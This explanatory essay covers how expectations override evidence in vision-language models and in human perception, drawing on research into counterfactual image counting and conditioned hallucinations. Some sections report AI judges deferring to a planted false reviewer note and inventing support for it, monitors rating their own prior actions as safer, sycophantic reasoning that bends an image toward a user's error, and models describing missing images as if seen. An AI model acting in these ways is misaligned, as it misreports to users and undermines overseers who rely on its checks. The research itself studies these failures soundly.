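# How strong expectations in AI models override evidence and mislead oversight

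## What does it mean for an expectation to override evidence?

People and AI systems both interpret new information based on what they already expect. This usually helps, but it goes wrong when the answer follows the expectation even though the input, fairly weighed, supports a different answer. One of the clearest examples involves vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. When asked how many legs a dog has in a photograph edited to give it five, these models often answer "four".

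Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tried this on five leading models of the time, using pictures of 68 mammals edited to have an extra leg. The models counted correctly only 2.5% of the time, but made no mistakes on the unedited pictures. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 newer models and still found a gap. The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on counterfactual ones, which are altered so that the usual answer is wrong.

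Developers also use AI models to check the work of other AI models, and people rely on those checks. A checker that expects sound work, and reports that the work is sound regardless of what the files contain, fails in the same way as the model that miscounted the dog's legs, but its error does more harm.

### How much evidence it takes

"Four" is the wrong answer about the picture, but whether it also reflects bad reasoning depends on how strong the expectation and the evidence were. Probability theory can quantify both.

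A prior is what a person or system considers likely before looking at the evidence. "Expectation" is a looser term that covers priors of any origin. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that a given dog has four legs rather than five. This figure is illustrative; real five-legged dogs are surely rarer, and edited pictures of them are probably more common.

The strength of the evidence is expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If a visual system reports "five legs" for 90% of five-legged dogs and, by mistake, for 0.9% of four-legged ones, then a report of five legs has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 0.9, or 100 to 1, in favour of five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the same method for medical tests, dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate.

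Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then takes one multiplication:

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

For the dog, 1,000/1 × 1/100 = 10/1, so the odds are still 10 to 1 for four legs. The image raises the probability of a fifth leg from about 0.1% to about 9%, but four remains the best single guess. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same numbers in *Bayes' rule* for a patient who is a thousand times as likely to be healthy as sick before testing positive. The test is a hundred times as likely to come out positive for a sick person as for a healthy one, so the patient is still ten times as likely to be healthy.

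The prior favours four by 1,000 to 1, so the evidence has to favour five by more than that to reverse the answer.

| Evidence in favour of five legs | Odds after looking | Probability of five legs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no information) | 1,000 to 1 for four | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 for four | 9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | even | 50% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 for five | 91% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 for five | 99% |

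Evidence can also accumulate. If two photographs each favour five by 100 to 1 and their errors are independent, together they favour it by 10,000 to 1, which is enough to reverse the conclusion. If the same system looks at the same photograph twice, it may repeat its first mistake, in which case the second look adds little or nothing.

Relying on a prior is reasonable when the evidence is weak, and human vision could not work without doing so. Nour and Nour (2017), in *Perceptual distortions and deceptions*, point out that an infinite number of three-dimensional scenes could produce the same flat image on the retina, so past experience has to narrow them down. They give the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire cube that a viewer can see in either of two orientations. The drawing fits both equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the viewer's prior determines which orientation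 they see.

If a photograph of a dog is blurry and its legs overlap, "four" is a sensible answer to how many legs it has. But when Alzahrani and colleagues showed people their edited test images for a few seconds each, the majority answer of 25 viewers per image was right 97.5% of the time. People also have strong expectations about animals, so evidence that settles the question for them that quickly can't be weak. If a model still gives the usual count, its expectation has overridden what the image shows.

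### Weighing quantities

Odds suit a choice between two hypotheses. For a quantity such as a weight or a length, the corresponding idea is precision: the inverse of variance, which measures how reliable a prior or an observation is taken to be, and so how much weight it gets. If both uncertainties follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

estimate = (prior precision × prior value + observation precision × observed value) ÷ (prior precision + observation precision)

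A clerk expects a parcel to weigh 10 kilograms, but the scale reads 20. If the expectation has precision 4 and the reading has precision 1, the estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 20) ÷ 5 = 12 kilograms. If the clerk instead trusts the scale and has only a vague idea of the parcel's weight, the precisions are swapped and the estimate is (1 × 10 + 4 × 20) ÷ 5 = 18 kilograms. The expectation and the reading are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because the clerk trusts each one to a different degree.

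We can also see the sum as a correction. The clerk starts at 10, finds an error of 10 between expectation and reading, and moves toward the reading by one fifth of the error in the first case and four fifths in the second.

However, the formula's weights depend only on the two precisions, not on the size of the disagreement. Precisions of 4 and 1 mean standard deviations of half a kilogram and one kilogram. If those precisions are right, a gap of ten kilograms is about nine standard deviations wide and should almost never occur. A sensible clerk would suspect that either the expectation or the scale is much less reliable than assumed, and would weigh the parcel again rather than settle on 12.

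Correcting a prediction by its error, in proportion to precision, is also the core of predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain perceives by predicting its input and adjusting the prediction when it is wrong. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference in the 1860s, and to a 1999 computer model by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard that reproduced some puzzling responses of cells in the visual cortex. In the standard version, the brain is a stack of layers, each of which predicts the activity of the one below and receives only the part of the signal that it failed to predict. According to *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues, 2021), noisy input barely changes a prior held with high precision, while a precise error changes a prior a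 lot. The theory is influential, though it has philosophical critics, and it is about brains. *Predictive Coding* notes that predictive coding computes an error at every layer, whereas modern machine-learning systems generally train on a single error at the output. The terms "prior" and "precision" are useful for describing what an AI model does with its input, but they don't imply that the model works like a cortex.

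### Three faults behind the same wrong answer

A model that says "four" about a five-legged dog may have gone wrong in quite different ways, and the answer alone doesn't reveal which.

The prior may be wrong for the case. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against a fifth leg might be right for dogs in a park. In a test set where half the pictures are edited to add one, the odds before looking should be even, so an image that favours five legs by 100 to 1 makes the final odds 100 to 1 for five. A reasoner who uses the park odds on the test set can multiply correctly and still reach the wrong answer. A checker can make the same mistake by taking the base rate of misconduct, meaning how common it is across all cases, from a different setting.

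A reasonable prior can also get too much weight relative to the evidence. Suppose a sharp photograph actually favours five over four by 100,000 to 1. A system that treats it as favouring five by only 100 to 1 will answer "four" when it should have been nearly certain of five. *From Computation to the First-Person*, a paper on hallucinations in schizophrenia, describes an equivalent error in which the brain overestimates the precision of the prior, or underestimates that of the senses, and the prior dominates the result. Nour and Nour borrow an illustration from Google researchers, who took an image network trained to recognise bananas and had it enhance anything banana-like in pure visual noise, and bananas appeared in the image.

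A prior can also come to dominate because the input has got worse, as happens with fatigue or failing eyesight. It is then correct to rely more on the prior, even if the person ends up seeing something that isn't there. This counts as a fault only if the system underestimated how reliable the evidence was.

The third possibility is that the system never examined the evidence. Then no likelihood ratio is applied, and the odds stay at the original 1,000 to 1. A sharper photograph or better rules for weighing it would make no difference unless the system looked at the photograph.

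Telling these apart requires an intervention, such as removing the evidence to see what changes. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced images with blanks and tested whether the model registered that the picture was gone, whether its distribution of possible answers depended on the picture, and whether it answered anyway. They tested nine open-weight models, for a total of 9,000 model-question pairs. They classed the model as blind to the missing image in 5.6% of pairs and as taking a shortcut through language in 18.6%. In both cases, the evidence seems to play little part in the answer. In another 28.1%, the model registered the missing image and its distribution of answers depended on the image, but it made up an answer anyway. The remaining 47.8% were sound refusals.

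That last kind of failure counts against the hope that a model will mention a problem it notices. But a blank image contains nothing that contradicts the expectation, so the test can show that a model uses its input but not how much weight the input would carry against a strong prior. To measure that, researchers need cases where the input and the prior conflict.

### Where an AI system's expectations come from

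A model's expectation that a dog has four legs comes from training. The model learns the usual number of legs, stripes and stars from vast amounts of text and images, and it applies that expectation to every later picture without being prompted. Vo and colleagues asked a neutral question, "How many legs does this animal have?", so that the wording could not suggest the answer.

Other expectations come with the task, in the instructions and the surrounding context. These matter especially for an AI judge, a model that grades another model's work, because the judge seldom gets the work alone. The prompt may also include a note from an earlier reviewer or a label from a cheaper first check. Such a note can act as a cue, meaning information that suggests an answer without being evidence for it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to inspect finished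 work and added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed it. Some verdicts that had been correct became wrong.

The judges left a record of their steps, so the researchers could see how they reached their answers. In some cases the judge stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note, which is close to never examining the evidence. In others it checked, stated the right conclusion, and deferred to the note anyway, which looks like giving an expectation too much weight. Some judges also invented support for the note. This doesn't fit neatly under any of the three faults, because the judge in effect replaced the evidence, whether or not it had examined it first.

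Deferring to a reviewer can be reasonable, because a real reviewer's note often carries information. If reviewers flag 90% of bad work and 10% of good work, a flag multiplies the odds that the work is bad by nine, and a judge that has seen nothing else should take it seriously. Brown and colleagues made their note worthless by design, always pointing it against the judge's usual verdict, but the judge had no way of knowing that. The deference is hard to defend because of what the judge had already found. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived in a database migration, then failed the work because the supposed expert had. That count should far outweigh a flag that shifts the odds by a factor of nine.

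A user's stated belief is another source of expectations. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view a user has expressed, whether or not it is true. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for sycophancy in the written reasoning of models that work with images, and distinguishes changes in a model's conclusion from changes in how it reads the image. One sign is that the model reasons to the correct answer, then switches to the user's wrong one without citing anything new in the image. Another is that it describes the visual features in a way that favors the user's mistake. The second seems worse for oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning, because the description would look like independent support for the user's belief.

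Finally, a model can take its expectation from its own earlier output. This is mainly a concern for monitors, models that check another model's actions or outputs for errors or misconduct, because developers often use the same model for both jobs. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the risk or correctness of an action, and changed only where the action appeared in the conversation. Models tended to rate it as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own previous turn than when a user presented it afresh. A model's earlier answer is poor evidence that the answer is right. If a model reads an image as favouring five by 100 to 1, and later counts its own "five" as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, it arrives at 10,000 to 1 without having learned anything new. Telling a model outright that it had written the action did not by itself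 produce the effect. The expectation came from the action's position in the conversation, which a developer setting up a monitor could easily overlook.

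## How far does expectation shape human perception?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied hallucinations by teaching people to expect something, taking it away, and seeing whether they still report it. The experimenter controls what people have learned to expect and knows what was present, so the method can test expectation directly against sensory input.

### Hearing a tone that isn't there

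Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, combined the method with brain scans. They first measured how loud a tone had to be for each participant to just detect it against white noise. Participants then completed 12 blocks of 30 trials. On each trial a checkerboard appeared, and they pressed a button to say whether they heard a tone, holding it down to show how confident they were. In the early blocks a just-audible tone usually came with the checkerboard, so participants learned to expect the tone when they saw the checkerboard. In later blocks the tone was more and more often missing or too faint to hear reliably. The researchers counted any report of a tone on a trial without one as a conditioned hallucination.

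The 59 participants came from four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but heard none, 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 had neither. This let the researchers separate the effect of hearing voices from the effect of being ill. All four groups reported tones that weren't there, but voice-hearers did so more often, whether or not they had a diagnosis. According to PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That's Teaching Scientists About Perception*, they were five times as likely to report an absent tone and 25–30% more confident about it. The groups were about equally good at detecting just-audible tones. Their answers differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would normally hear it a quarter of the time. Expectation should matter most on those trials because the evidence is weakest.

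To explain the difference, Powers and colleagues fitted a computer model to the answers. The model tracks three beliefs: whether there is a tone on this trial, how reliably checkerboards and tones go together, and how quickly that relationship is changing. Another number sets the weight of the prior expectation relative to the sound, where 1 means they count equally and anything higher favors the expectation. This number was higher in the voice-hearers, again regardless of diagnosis, and they also believed more strongly that checkerboards and tones went together. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, failed to register that the relationship was becoming less stable.

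These groups were small, and the weight on the prior is estimated from people's button presses, but a much larger study had similar results. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran the task online with 447 people, pairing the tone with pictures of spiders or flowers. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about hallucination-like experiences more often reported hearing the tone when it was absent, and the model's estimates showed them putting more weight on their priors. The association was weak, though. A score one standard deviation higher went with about an eighth of a standard deviation more reliance on priors. More anxious people tended to give more weight to the sound instead.

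The effect also depends on how researchers set up the task. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies with results ranging from no effect to at least one conditioned hallucination in 95% of participants. Studies that had people make a decision on each training trial tended to find more hallucinations than studies in which people only watched and listened, possibly because making decisions kept their attention on the pairing.

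### Are the priors too strong or too weak?

Powers and colleagues' result supports the strong-prior account, in which people hallucinate because they give their expectations too much weight. *Hallucinations and Strong Priors* (Corlett, Horga and colleagues, 2018) makes the general case for this account. It cites work from independent laboratories in which overly precise priors produced hallucinations in healthy people, and people who hallucinate in daily life were more susceptible to the effect.

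For psychosis as a whole, however, the standard predictive processing account has been almost the reverse. As Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, it holds that priors are too imprecise, or that the brain treats sensory signals as more precise than they are, so perception follows the input too closely. One piece of evidence is that people with psychosis are less susceptible to some visual illusions that depend on priors.

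A weak prior could make someone hear a voice because the brain normally predicts the effects of its own actions. When people speak, the brain predicts the sound and dampens its response to it, and something similar may happen with inner speech. If the prediction is too weak, the brain doesn't dampen its response to the person's own inner speech, which is then surprising and seems to come from someone else. Sterzer and colleagues cite a finding that patients with more severe hallucinations showed less of this dampening in the part of the brain that handles touch. The evidence from speech itself is more mixed. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes some studies that link weaker prediction of one's own speech to worse hallucinations, but notes that the link is far from consistent.

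Some of the disagreement is hard to settle from behaviour alone. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* points out that a person can become too confident in a prior either because the prior is overly precise or because they put too little trust in the silence that contradicts it. For the clerk with the parcel, doubling the precision of the expectation or halving the precision of the scale gives the same estimate, about 11.1 kilograms instead of 12.

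Both accounts could also be right, each about a different kind of prior. In *Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis*, people at risk of psychosis had weaker perceptual priors than people in a first episode. The first-episode patients had stronger cognitive priors (expectations that come from higher-level knowledge) than either the at-risk group or healthy controls. A single measure of how much someone relies on priors would not separate the two kinds.

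Some people with schizophrenia weigh priors much as other people do. Rohe, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, showed flashes and played beeps to 17 patients and 23 controls, who had to count one and ignore the other. When participants counted flashes, the number of beeps shifted their counts toward it by similar amounts in both groups. The patients gave slightly too much weight to their expectations about the number, but they were on medication and had few symptoms. These results are roughly what one would expect if overweighted priors come and go with hallucinations.

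More recent work has tried to make the theories specific enough to disprove. In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) simulated people listening for a signal in noise, changing one feature of the simulated listener at a time. They checked whether each change reproduced two well-established findings: people prone to hallucinations report a signal more readily, and they are more confident when they report one that isn't there.

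In their model, a listener's expectation of a signal changes after each trial:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − belief about the outcome)

The outcome is 1 if there was a signal and 0 if there wasn't. Buck and colleagues represented a strong prior as a low learning rate, since a slow learner keeps old beliefs despite new evidence. This version failed on both counts. It may have failed because a listener who starts out expecting a signal half the time has prior odds of 1 to 1, which favor neither answer, and learning slowly preserves that neutral starting point.

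As an illustration, a listener might start with an 80% expectation of a signal, or odds of 4 to 1. If a silent trial gives evidence of 2 to 1 against a signal, the listener still believes there was one, at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation falls from 80% to 67% after this one mistake, and the bias soon wears off. With a rate of 0.01, it falls only to about 79%. In the simulations, an initial bias combined with slow learning passed both tests.

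The strong-prior account is still viable, but only if the prior is biased from the start. The training in Powers and colleagues' task could supply that bias. Training can't supply it in tasks where the share of trials containing a signal stays at half throughout, yet people who hallucinate report more signals there too, which suggests that they brought the bias with them. Buck and colleagues' test doesn't directly check Powers and colleagues' explanation, because Buck and colleagues' model has no separate setting for the weight of the prior on a given trial. The test doesn't support weak priors either. Fast learning, the model's closest equivalent to a weak prior, made listeners more confident in their false reports but no more likely to report a signal. Several other changes to the model passed the test, including learning faster from signals than from silence, and the simulations showed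 that standard tasks can't reliably distinguish the remaining explanations.

Where a prior comes from also seems to matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested healthy adults on words distorted to sound like harsh whispering. In the main experiment, 98 people heard a badly distorted word, then either typed their own guess or saw a written word, which the researchers described as the guess of an imperfect speech-recognition program. They then heard a word five times, each time more clearly. Half the time, the prior (the typed guess or the written word) matched this repeated word. To make a typed guess match, the researchers turned it into a distorted recording and played that.

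When the prior was wrong, people gave it up as the sound became clearer, but they needed clearer sound to abandon their own guesses than to abandon the written words. Part of this difference may come from repeated mishearing rather than self-trust. A wrong guess came from the same distorted recording that people then heard again, and someone who mishears a sound once will probably mishear it the same way the second time.

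That can't easily explain the differences between people. Those more prone to hallucinations held on more to their own wrong guesses, but not to wrong written words, and correct written words helped them less. They gave too much weight to one kind of prior and too little to another, so their priors can't be described as simply too strong or too weak. The effect was small. On a scale from −1 (answer identical to the prior) to 1 (identical to the word played), a difference of one standard deviation in hallucination-proneness changed the score by about 0.04.

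### How an early choice changes later evidence

People's own guesses also have a hold on them in much simpler tasks, and in people with no tendency to hallucinate. Talluri and colleagues showed this in 2018 by interrupting people halfway through the evidence. Participants watched moving dots or a series of numbers and made a two-way choice, such as whether the numbers averaged above or below 50. They then saw more evidence and gave a final estimate. A follow-up paper, *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, sets out the model:

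final estimate = w₁ × evidence before the choice + w₂ × evidence after the choice + noise

The researchers fitted this model separately to trials in which the later evidence agreed with the choice and trials in which it disagreed. The weight w₂ was larger when the evidence agreed. This difference is a measure of confirmation bias, and it appeared even though participants had no stake in the answer.

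Committing to a choice seems to make confirmation bias worse. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) had 30 people watch a sequence of 12 discs and estimate the centre of the region they came from. After six discs, participants either chose whether the centre lay to the left or right of a line, or saw a cue that gave the correct side 75% of the time. They then gave more weight to later discs that agreed with their choice or the cue, but choices had the larger effect even though they were less accurate. On the closely balanced trials that the researchers analysed, people's choices were right 58.9% of the time and the cues 67.1%.

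Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, suggest that confirmation bias can arise without any attachment to the choice, because the brain counts its early evidence more than once. Suppose someone watching a cloud of dots believes, at 4 to 1, that it is drifting left. The next glimpse, taken alone, favours right by 2 to 1, so the odds for left should fall to 2 to 1. The visual system uses the person's existing belief to interpret an unclear glimpse, so it combines 4 to 1 for left with 2 to 1 for right and passes on an interpretation that favours left by 2 to 1. But if the part of the brain that makes the decision treats this interpretation as fresh evidence, it multiplies 4 to 1 by 2 to 1 and gets 8 to 1 for left instead of 2 to 1.

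An ideal observer would avoid this by dividing out the expectation before updating. In Lange and colleagues' simulations, observers that could only approximate the calculation divided out too little, so they kept counting early evidence as if it were new.

The model also predicts when the bias should appear. It should be strong when each glimpse is unclear but the glimpses predict one another well, as with faint motion that keeps going in one direction. It should be weak when each piece of evidence is clear but reveals little about the overall answer, as when people hear clicks in both ears and decide which side has more. Each click is easy to place, but it hardly predicts where the next one will be, so there's little expectation to feed back. If the brain also gradually forgets old evidence, later evidence can even count for more. Lange and colleagues tested this in a visual task by changing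 how clear each piece of evidence was and how much it revealed about the answer. Each observer's bias shifted between early and late evidence as predicted, which could explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies about which evidence people overweight.

### Seeing wrongly and reporting wrongly

In all these experiments, the researchers learn what people perceived mainly from what they report. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argued that relying on such reports had misled psychologists. Many studies had reported that beliefs, desires or emotions change what people see, but they argued that these effects could instead come from judgement, memory, shifts of attention, or participants giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. They didn't deny that vision has its own assumptions, such as those that let it build a three-dimensional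 scene from a flat image.

People see wrongly when expectation changes the percept itself, and report wrongly when the percept was accurate but an error came later, in judgement, memory or the choice of answer. Someone who reports a tone when none was played might have heard one, or might have heard little or nothing and decided that a tone was likely.

It can be hard to tell whether people's perceptions have changed or only their reports. Fry and colleagues describe an older conditioning experiment in which the experimenter paired tones with colours and told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they could identify the colours accurately. The participants reported more conditioned hallucinations than people in a similar study without the threat. Fear for their jobs might have changed what they saw, but it might just as well have changed what they were willing to say.

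Signal detection theory, the usual statistical tool, doesn't resolve whether expectation changes what people perceive or only what they report. It separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a tone from no tone) from the criterion (how readily the person says yes). In Martin and colleagues' study, participants with a stronger fear of spiders falsely reported more tones early in the spider version of the task and fewer later on. Their criterion changed, while their sensitivity stayed the same. This doesn't show that only their reporting changed, because an expectation that made people hear tones would add yeses on trials with and without a tone, which can also show up as a change of criterion.

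In a commentary on Firestone and Scholl's paper, Gary Lupyan argued that attention and memory are among the ways that knowledge changes perception, so an effect that works through them still counts as an effect on perception. The disagreement is partly about where perception ends, and experiments won't settle that part.

Brain recordings suggest more directly that people did hear something. Powers and colleagues located the areas that respond to real tones, and found them more active when participants reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. This doesn't prove that the expectation was the cause, since activity in those areas may vary at random and sometimes be high enough to be mistaken for a tone. *Dynamic predictive templates in perception* adds that false reports in detection experiments have specific perceptual content biased toward what the person experienced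 before, which a general readiness to say yes wouldn't produce.

Expectation probably makes people see and hear things wrongly, at least when the input is faint or noisy. But it can also take effect after the brain has registered the evidence correctly. Park and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity while people watched the discs. The parietal cortex, an area that handles visual position, precisely encoded discs that contradicted a participant's earlier choice, but that information contributed less to the final estimate than information from discs that agreed with the choice.

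This seems to conflict with Lange and colleagues' model, in which expectation alters the sensory signal itself. The tasks may explain the difference, because Park and colleagues' discs were easy to see, while the model predicts the strongest distortion when each glimpse is unclear.

Whether an error can be corrected depends on where it happens. If the brain never encodes the contradicting evidence properly, that information is lost and the person would have to look again. If the brain encodes the evidence but doesn't use it, as Park and colleagues found, people may be able to correct the bias by deliberate effort. The AI judge made this second, recoverable kind of error when it marked a database migration as failed after confirming that every row had arrived.

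## Do vision models report what an image shows or what is usual?

Researchers studying human perception have to infer what people saw from what they report. Tests of vision-language models also rely on reports, but they allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can ask the same question about an ordinary picture and an altered copy of it. A model that answers from the image should do about equally well on both, while one that answers from expectation will do well only on the ordinary picture.

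### Altered images in 2025

The five-legged dogs came from a larger test in which Vo and colleagues used seven kinds of picture. Five showed animals with an extra leg, altered logos (such as an Adidas-style shoe with four stripes), flags with a star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with one piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. The other two were optical illusions redrawn so that the well-known answer was wrong, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours.

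The five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual answer. The accuracy figure includes the illusions, where the questions were yes-or-no and the models did no better than chance. Across the other six kinds of picture, average accuracy was about 11%.

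The models also did badly on yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They answered correctly for all the unaltered pictures but only 25% of the altered ones. This result is weaker than it looks, because the correct answer was "yes" for every unaltered picture and "no" for every altered one. A model biased toward answering yes would produce the same pattern, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their own test.

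Vo and colleagues then removed the background from the altered pictures, or changed it beyond recognition. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. The background apparently helps trigger the usual answer. But usual answers fell by 41 points while correct ones rose by only 21. About half of the answers that no longer followed expectation were still wrong, so some of the models' trouble was with counting itself.

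### CounterCount

Some of the 2025 pictures would be hard for a model to count regardless of what it expected. A full-size Go board, for instance, has 19 lines in each direction. Alzahrani and colleagues reduced this problem in CounterCount by keeping most counts small. They made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, covering 379 subjects. The altered images include a parrot with four legs, a car with six wheels and a Hello Kitty with one eye. An image generator drew each ordinary picture and then edited it. People checked every pair and had the generator redo the ones that failed.

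Fourteen of the 16 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from the summer of 2026. For each picture, the model chose among four numbers: the true count, the usual count and two others.

Every model did worse on the altered pictures than on the ordinary ones. The models' average score fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. Models' scores on ordinary pictures poorly predicted their scores on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

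### Expectation or poor counting?

On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual count and 11.4% were some other wrong number, so 77% of the errors were the usual count. A model that couldn't count and picked at random among the three wrong options would choose the usual count only a third of the time. When models had to supply the number themselves, the usual count still made up about 74% of their errors, so the list of options doesn't explain the pattern either.

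Poor counting could produce some of these errors, though. If a dog has five legs and a model misses one, it will say "four", which is also the usual count.

Images with a part removed help to separate the two explanations. When an edit removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, the models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when an edit added something. A model that overlooked details would report fewer than three legs on a three-legged animal, not four. Counting a leg twice could explain an occasional answer of four, but probably not errors in about two-thirds of cases.

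Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one. Absence may also be weaker evidence, because in an ordinary photograph a fourth leg could be hidden behind the others. This explains little here, since the edited area was fully visible and people were rarely fooled. Overlooking missing parts is a problem in practice because many faults an inspector looks for are omissions, such as a missing bolt or an unsigned page.

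On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as one would expect if larger numbers are harder to count. On ordinary pictures, accuracy didn't decline at all, although a model that really counted would have more trouble with a normal spider's eight legs than with a normal parrot's two. The models seem to have known the answers for the ordinary pictures without counting, so their high scores there are little evidence that they can count. The decline on altered pictures also means that weak counting explains part of the failure at higher numbers.

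Vo and colleagues invented a set of patterned grids, so no model could have learned in training what a particular cell should contain. The models still got only 22% right, and 56% of their errors followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Models can evidently form an expectation from a single picture, but the other 44% of errors were miscounts of some other kind, a much larger share than in CounterCount.

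### Strength of expectation and clarity of image

If expectation drives these errors, they should be more common where expectation is stronger. CounterCount's results loosely fit this prediction. Models gave the usual count for 73% of altered bugs but only 9% of altered houses. Every normal insect has six legs, whereas the number of chimneys on a house varies. But insect legs are also thin and numerous, which may make them harder to count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expectation.

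Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured the strength of expectation separately. They used pictures of odd scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where one would expect a parrot. Eleven open-weight models first completed a sentence about the scene without seeing the picture, and the researchers recorded how strongly each model preferred the expected word. They then showed the picture at different levels of blur or visual noise. A simple equation described how often the models went with the picture:

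log-odds of answering from the picture = a × log(clarity) − b × strength of expectation + c

Here a and b are weights fitted to each model's answers, and c is a constant. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the equation has the form of Bayes' rule. Both weights were reliably above zero in 10 of the 11 models, and a clearer picture generally helped about as much whether the expectation was weak or strong.

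So these models weigh the picture against what they expect. But the equation accounted for only 3–10% of the variation in their answers, too little to predict what a model will do with any one picture. Vankadaru and DuTell also didn't test whether the weights were right, so a model could take both into account and still give its expectation far too much weight.

There was also a limit to how much clarity helped. When the researchers restored only the odd object in a heavily blurred picture, the share of answers based on the picture rose by 10 to 35 points. Sharpening the object in a picture that was already clear didn't help. The eagle was already easy to see there, so the remaining errors must have had some other cause.

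### What loosens the usual answer

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of weakening the expectation, and each gained a few points.

| Change | Models tested | Change in accuracy on altered images | Change in usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
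| Longer reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |

Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise. Changing the question from "this parrot" to "this animal" made almost no difference, which suggests that models recall the usual count when they recognise the subject by sight, without needing its name. The gain from blurring is much smaller than the 21 points that Vo and colleagues got by removing backgrounds. However, the two tests used different models and pictures, and a sharp, feathered leg on a blurred background still looks like part of a bird.

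The warning told models that some images were digitally altered, that counts might be unrealistic, and that they should count only what they saw. This should have helped a great deal if the models' main fault was using a prior from the wrong setting, such as the odds for dogs in a park, but average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Either the prior wasn't the main problem, or the models also gave the warning too little weight.

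In Vo and colleagues' data, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy only up to a point. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning lengthened, then declined. Usual answers became steadily rarer, so the longest reasoning more often ended in answers that were neither usual nor correct. This is only a correlation, and models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest. When one model, o4-mini, was given tools to crop and zoom, its accuracy rose from 23% to 25%, but it used them on only 30% of the questions.

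Giving models a close-up of the altered area directly also has uneven results. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), cropped and enlarged views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open-weight models and made some of them worse.

### What models do without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any picture attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

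Without a picture, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a model has only its prior to go on. A guess would be fine if the model labelled it as one. Presenting it as an observation is wrong because a user whose photograph failed to upload can't tell the difference. The companies' chat apps detected the missing picture more often than the versions that developers connect to. But when the researchers added a line saying there was one attachment, the apps failed about as often as the developer versions.

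The models didn't always invent the most common finding. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, a mole, a brain scan or a tissue slide, 200 times for each type, and told it that an image was attached when none was. Diseases together outnumbered normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the frequent diagnoses. This may be because published cases are usually cases of disease. A model's expectations come from its training data, where base rates can differ a lot from those in a clinic.

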